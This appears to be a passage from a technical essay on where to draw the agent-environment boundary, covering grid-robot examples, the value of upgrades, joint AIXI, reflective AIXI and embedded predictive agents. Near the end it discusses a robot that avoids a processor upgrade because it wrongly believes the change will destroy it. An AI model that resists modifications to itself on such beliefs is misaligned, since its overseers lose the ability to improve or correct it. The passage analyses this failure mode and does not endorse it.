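During the drop, the second cell takes its value from the board above it instead of from the camera, so the same reading and interior can lead to different results depending on what the gripper is carrying. Once the board is in place, the small interior still doesn't work, because the decision cell now reads two cells outside it. The large interior works with the camera alone. The robot now has four two-valued cells instead of two, which raises the number of configurations from 4 to 16.

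The condition must hold for every possible state of the grid, including those with a gripper overhead, so only the boundary with all 14 inputs fully meets it. The other two boundaries work as long as nothing disturbs the row. A designer can either switch from the small interior to the large one, which leaves one tick that neither describes, or use all 14 inputs throughout and treat the arriving board as an observation.

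This second option also applies to the robot in the corridor that damaged its memory board. If the slip counts as an observation, the damaged memory is a result of the robot's full history, and the robot is still following a policy. That policy includes forgetting the note after a slip, so the boundary still correctly describes what the robot does. But the standard value recursion takes the maximum over A after every history, as if the robot could still choose the best action after a slip. It can't, so the recursion overestimated the value of the robot with the unreliable board, giving 0.80 instead of 0.77.

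A faster processor raises a further problem, because k, the number of ticks per step, is fixed for the whole run. Suppose the old processor needs four ticks for a decision and the new one needs two. If k = 4, the new processor makes two decisions per step, and only the second appears as an action. With k = 1, the same boundary covers both processors, and the old one is a policy that does nothing for three ticks out of four.

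### How moving the boundary changes values

A designer who redraws the boundary must be careful when comparing values from before and after the change. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* gives an example with two equally likely situations and only one possible action, which earns 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner can represent only one estimate for both situations, which is 0.5.

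If the boundary lies where the two situations still look different, the estimate is off by 0.5 each time, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. If a processing step that merges the two situations counts as part of the environment, there is one situation with a random reward, so the estimate is exactly right and the theorem guarantees 0.5. The learner behaves identically and earns 0.5 on average in both cases. The paper's remedy is to base the theory on assumptions that refer only to the learner's own functions and to data it could naturally collect, since these don't depend on the boundary.

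The same kind of shift can determine whether an upgrade has any value. Suppose a red light means that the parcel is behind the left door, a green light means that it is behind the right door, and the two colors are equally likely. The robot has a chip that turns its camera images gray, so the lights look the same. If the chip is part of the environment, the best policy finds the parcel half the time with the old chip and every time with a color chip, so the upgrade is worth 0.5. If the chip is part of the agent, the environment already supplies the colors, so the best policy is worth 1 with either chip and the upgrade is worth nothing.

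The standard formula gave a faster processor no value for the same reason, since it assumes that everything on the agent's side already works perfectly. A designer who wants to value an upgrade should therefore treat the part that will change as part of the environment, as the earlier examples did with cameras and hammers.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the choice of boundary is arbitrary. They think whether something is an agent depends on a "reference frame", which consists of a boundary and standards for deciding whether the thing causes its own actions, has a meaningful goal and adapts. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on how the person is using it. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. They also leave open how to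 choose a frame, but suggest the choice could depend on how well the frame predicts or explains behavior.

The grid example suggests that the choice is less arbitrary than this. Once the board is in place, choosing the small interior with the camera as input is a mistake, because the interior's state and the camera input don't determine what the interior does next. Among the boundaries that work, an observer might prefer the one with the fewest inputs, which is the large interior, with one input cell instead of 14. By this standard, the best boundary can change when the robot changes. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, makes the related suggestion that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

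### Starting without an agent

Redrawing the boundary between agent and environment assumes that an agent has already been picked out. *Open Ended Intelligence* rejects this starting point. It argues that a model that begins with an agent, an environment and a goal leaves out the process that formed them, which the paper considers a kind of intelligence in itself. According to the paper, the usual definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, misses this kind because somebody or something has to identify a problem before an agent can solve it.

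The argument draws on a dispute about experience. Hume held that all knowledge comes from experience, but experience seems to require a subject to have it. Kant replied that the subject must already possess certain categories, such as space and time. The paper follows the philosopher Gilles Deleuze in assuming neither subjects nor objects at the start, and examines how both could form.

With this approach, researchers can try to explain when a hammer becomes part of a robot, whereas in the agent-environment framework a designer has to decide. But the paper also gives up fixed actions, observations and goals, and without them nobody can calculate how valuable the hammer is to the robot. The paper acknowledges that an idea with fewer assumptions is harder to formalize.

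The Game of Life offers a compromise in which the cells and their rule exist before any agent does. An observer can therefore watch for a region that begins to depend on only a few of the cells around it, then follow that region as it grows, moves or breaks up. The observer still needs a utility function to judge whether any of these changes is an improvement.

### Joint AIXI

Another approach is to remove the boundary from the agent's own model of the world. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI does this by predicting its actions and observations as one sequence. It still chooses actions by looking for the plan with the highest expected reward, using a universal mixture to predict what will follow each action.

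As a result, the agent's actions become evidence about the world. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely: the robot fits a memory board with probability 0.9 and rewards are plentiful, or it fits the board with probability 0.1 and rewards are scarce. AIXI keeps both weights at 0.5 until the next observation. Joint AIXI raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9 when it considers fitting the board, so it expects high rewards even if the board does nothing. The self-modeling agent could make a similar mistake about its owner's warehouses.

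Joint AIXI can fail to learn the environment that returns each action as a reward, at least if an adversary picks the actions. AIXI's mixture gives this environment some positive weight w, so the probability it assigns to every reward so far matching its action never falls below w. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI's mixture, some sequence of actions that no program can generate makes this probability fall to zero. However long the rewards have matched, the probability that the next one will match keeps dropping again. The two mixtures differ because joint AIXI weights its hypotheses by how well they predict the actions as well as the rewards, so a hypothesis that is wrong about the rewards can still gain weight.

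Rescaling the probabilities removes this failure in deterministic environments. Some of the mixture's hypotheses are programs that may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Suppose the mixture gives 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.2 to a reward of 0, with 0.2 missing. Dividing by the total of 0.8 turns these into 0.75 and 0.25.

Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with random outcomes, although the question is still open. The parcel robot's camera makes random errors, so the result doesn't cover it. They also have no proof that joint AIXI learns quickly from the actions it chooses, which they would need to match the known results for AIXI.

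### Reflective AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses leave out worlds that contain AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow, and each works out its best response. The first agent's best response may not be on the second agent's list. If the second agent adds it, its predictions change, so its best response may also change and no longer be on the first agent's list. The agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses of agents who use that set.

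Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found such a set in 2015 using a reflective oracle. Programs can query the oracle about whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than p, and the given program may query the same oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and then output the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with either answer.

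A program with access to this oracle can compute reflective AIXI, so reflective AIXI's hypotheses can include worlds that contain the agent. In these worlds, reflective AIXI avoids joint AIXI's problem of having no hypothesis that covers the agent's own behavior.

A program can approximate one of these oracles by revising its answers until they settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives reflective AIXI an approximation that can stop at any time and return its best answer so far, and that nobody has shown as good a result for AIXI. Unlike reflective AIXI itself, the approximation would benefit from a faster processor, because it could make more revisions before it had to act. But the theory describes the answer the approximation approaches, not how good its answer will be after, say, ten seconds, which an agent needs to know when deciding whether to fit the processor.

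### Hypotheses that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the joint prediction of actions and observations with hypotheses rich enough to include the agent. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a single program that generates the agent's actions and its observations in turn. From a mixture ρ of these universes, the agent obtains two predictions:

ρ(a | h), the probability that it will take action a after history h

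ρ(o | ha), the probability of observation o if it does

The paper describes two models, an environment model and what it calls a self-model, although the self-model predicts the agent's actions and not its performance. Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it keeps those beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment. In this paper, as in joint AIXI, the two sets of beliefs can influence each other.

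The paper's main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent defects if it treats its choice as separate from the world. An embedded agent can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its twin will do the same, and so may cooperate. The paper accepts that an agent should ignore such evidence if it is separate from the world it models, but argues that an agent inside the world shouldn't.

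A universe can also represent how a processor affects the agent's choices, which AIXI's hypotheses can't. For example, it can specify that the parcel robot opens a door at once with a slow processor and looks first with a fast one. Whether the agent values the fast processor depends on how it plans. If it plans all its later actions, it replaces its self-model with the best policy it can find and expects to look first with either processor, so the fast one adds no value. If it plans only one step and uses its self-model to predict the rest, it can value its position at 0.72 with the fast processor and 0.5 with the slow one, a difference of 0.22. But the self-model must have learned this difference from a robot that chooses worse when it has less time. The paper's ideal agents don't choose worse with less time, so the calculation applies only to limited agents that imitate them.

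The paper proves that if the environment is a program with access to the oracle, the universe formed by that environment and the agents in it is among the agents' hypotheses. Their predictions of what they will do and observe therefore become accurate over time. The paper also develops a second oracle, which answers questions about the mixture ρ directly. This oracle is closer to ordinary prediction by weighted programs, but all agents must start with the same weights, and each can ask only a limited number of questions per action, which limits how many steps ahead it can plan.

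Accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions. The paper proves that for any deterministic policy, however bad, an agent can hold beliefs that make the policy look best and that its observations will never contradict. A robot that wrongly expects a new processor to destroy it won't install the processor, so it never finds out that it was wrong, like the agent that never pressed the harmless button. An embedded agent can also treat its own decision to install the processor as evidence that it lives in a world where things go badly. More exploration could correct these beliefs, but random exploration could also disable the robot.

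In a related result, the paper disproves a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that their "sensible off-policy" condition for Self-AIXI holds except in some exotic cases. It constructs a computable environment and a reference machine for which Self-AIXI never learns to choose as well as an agent that plans all the way ahead. The same failure can occur with any fixed planning depth. An agent avoids it by looking further ahead and calculating more exactly as time passes.

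All of these agents depend on an oracle that no computer can run exactly, and the agents in a given world must all use the same one. According to the paper, practical approximations will probably lack the true universe among their hypotheses in most cases. The paper leaves open how much of their accuracy the agents would then keep, and how an embedded agent could safely change its own decision algorithm or goals so that the new version still served the old one's goals.
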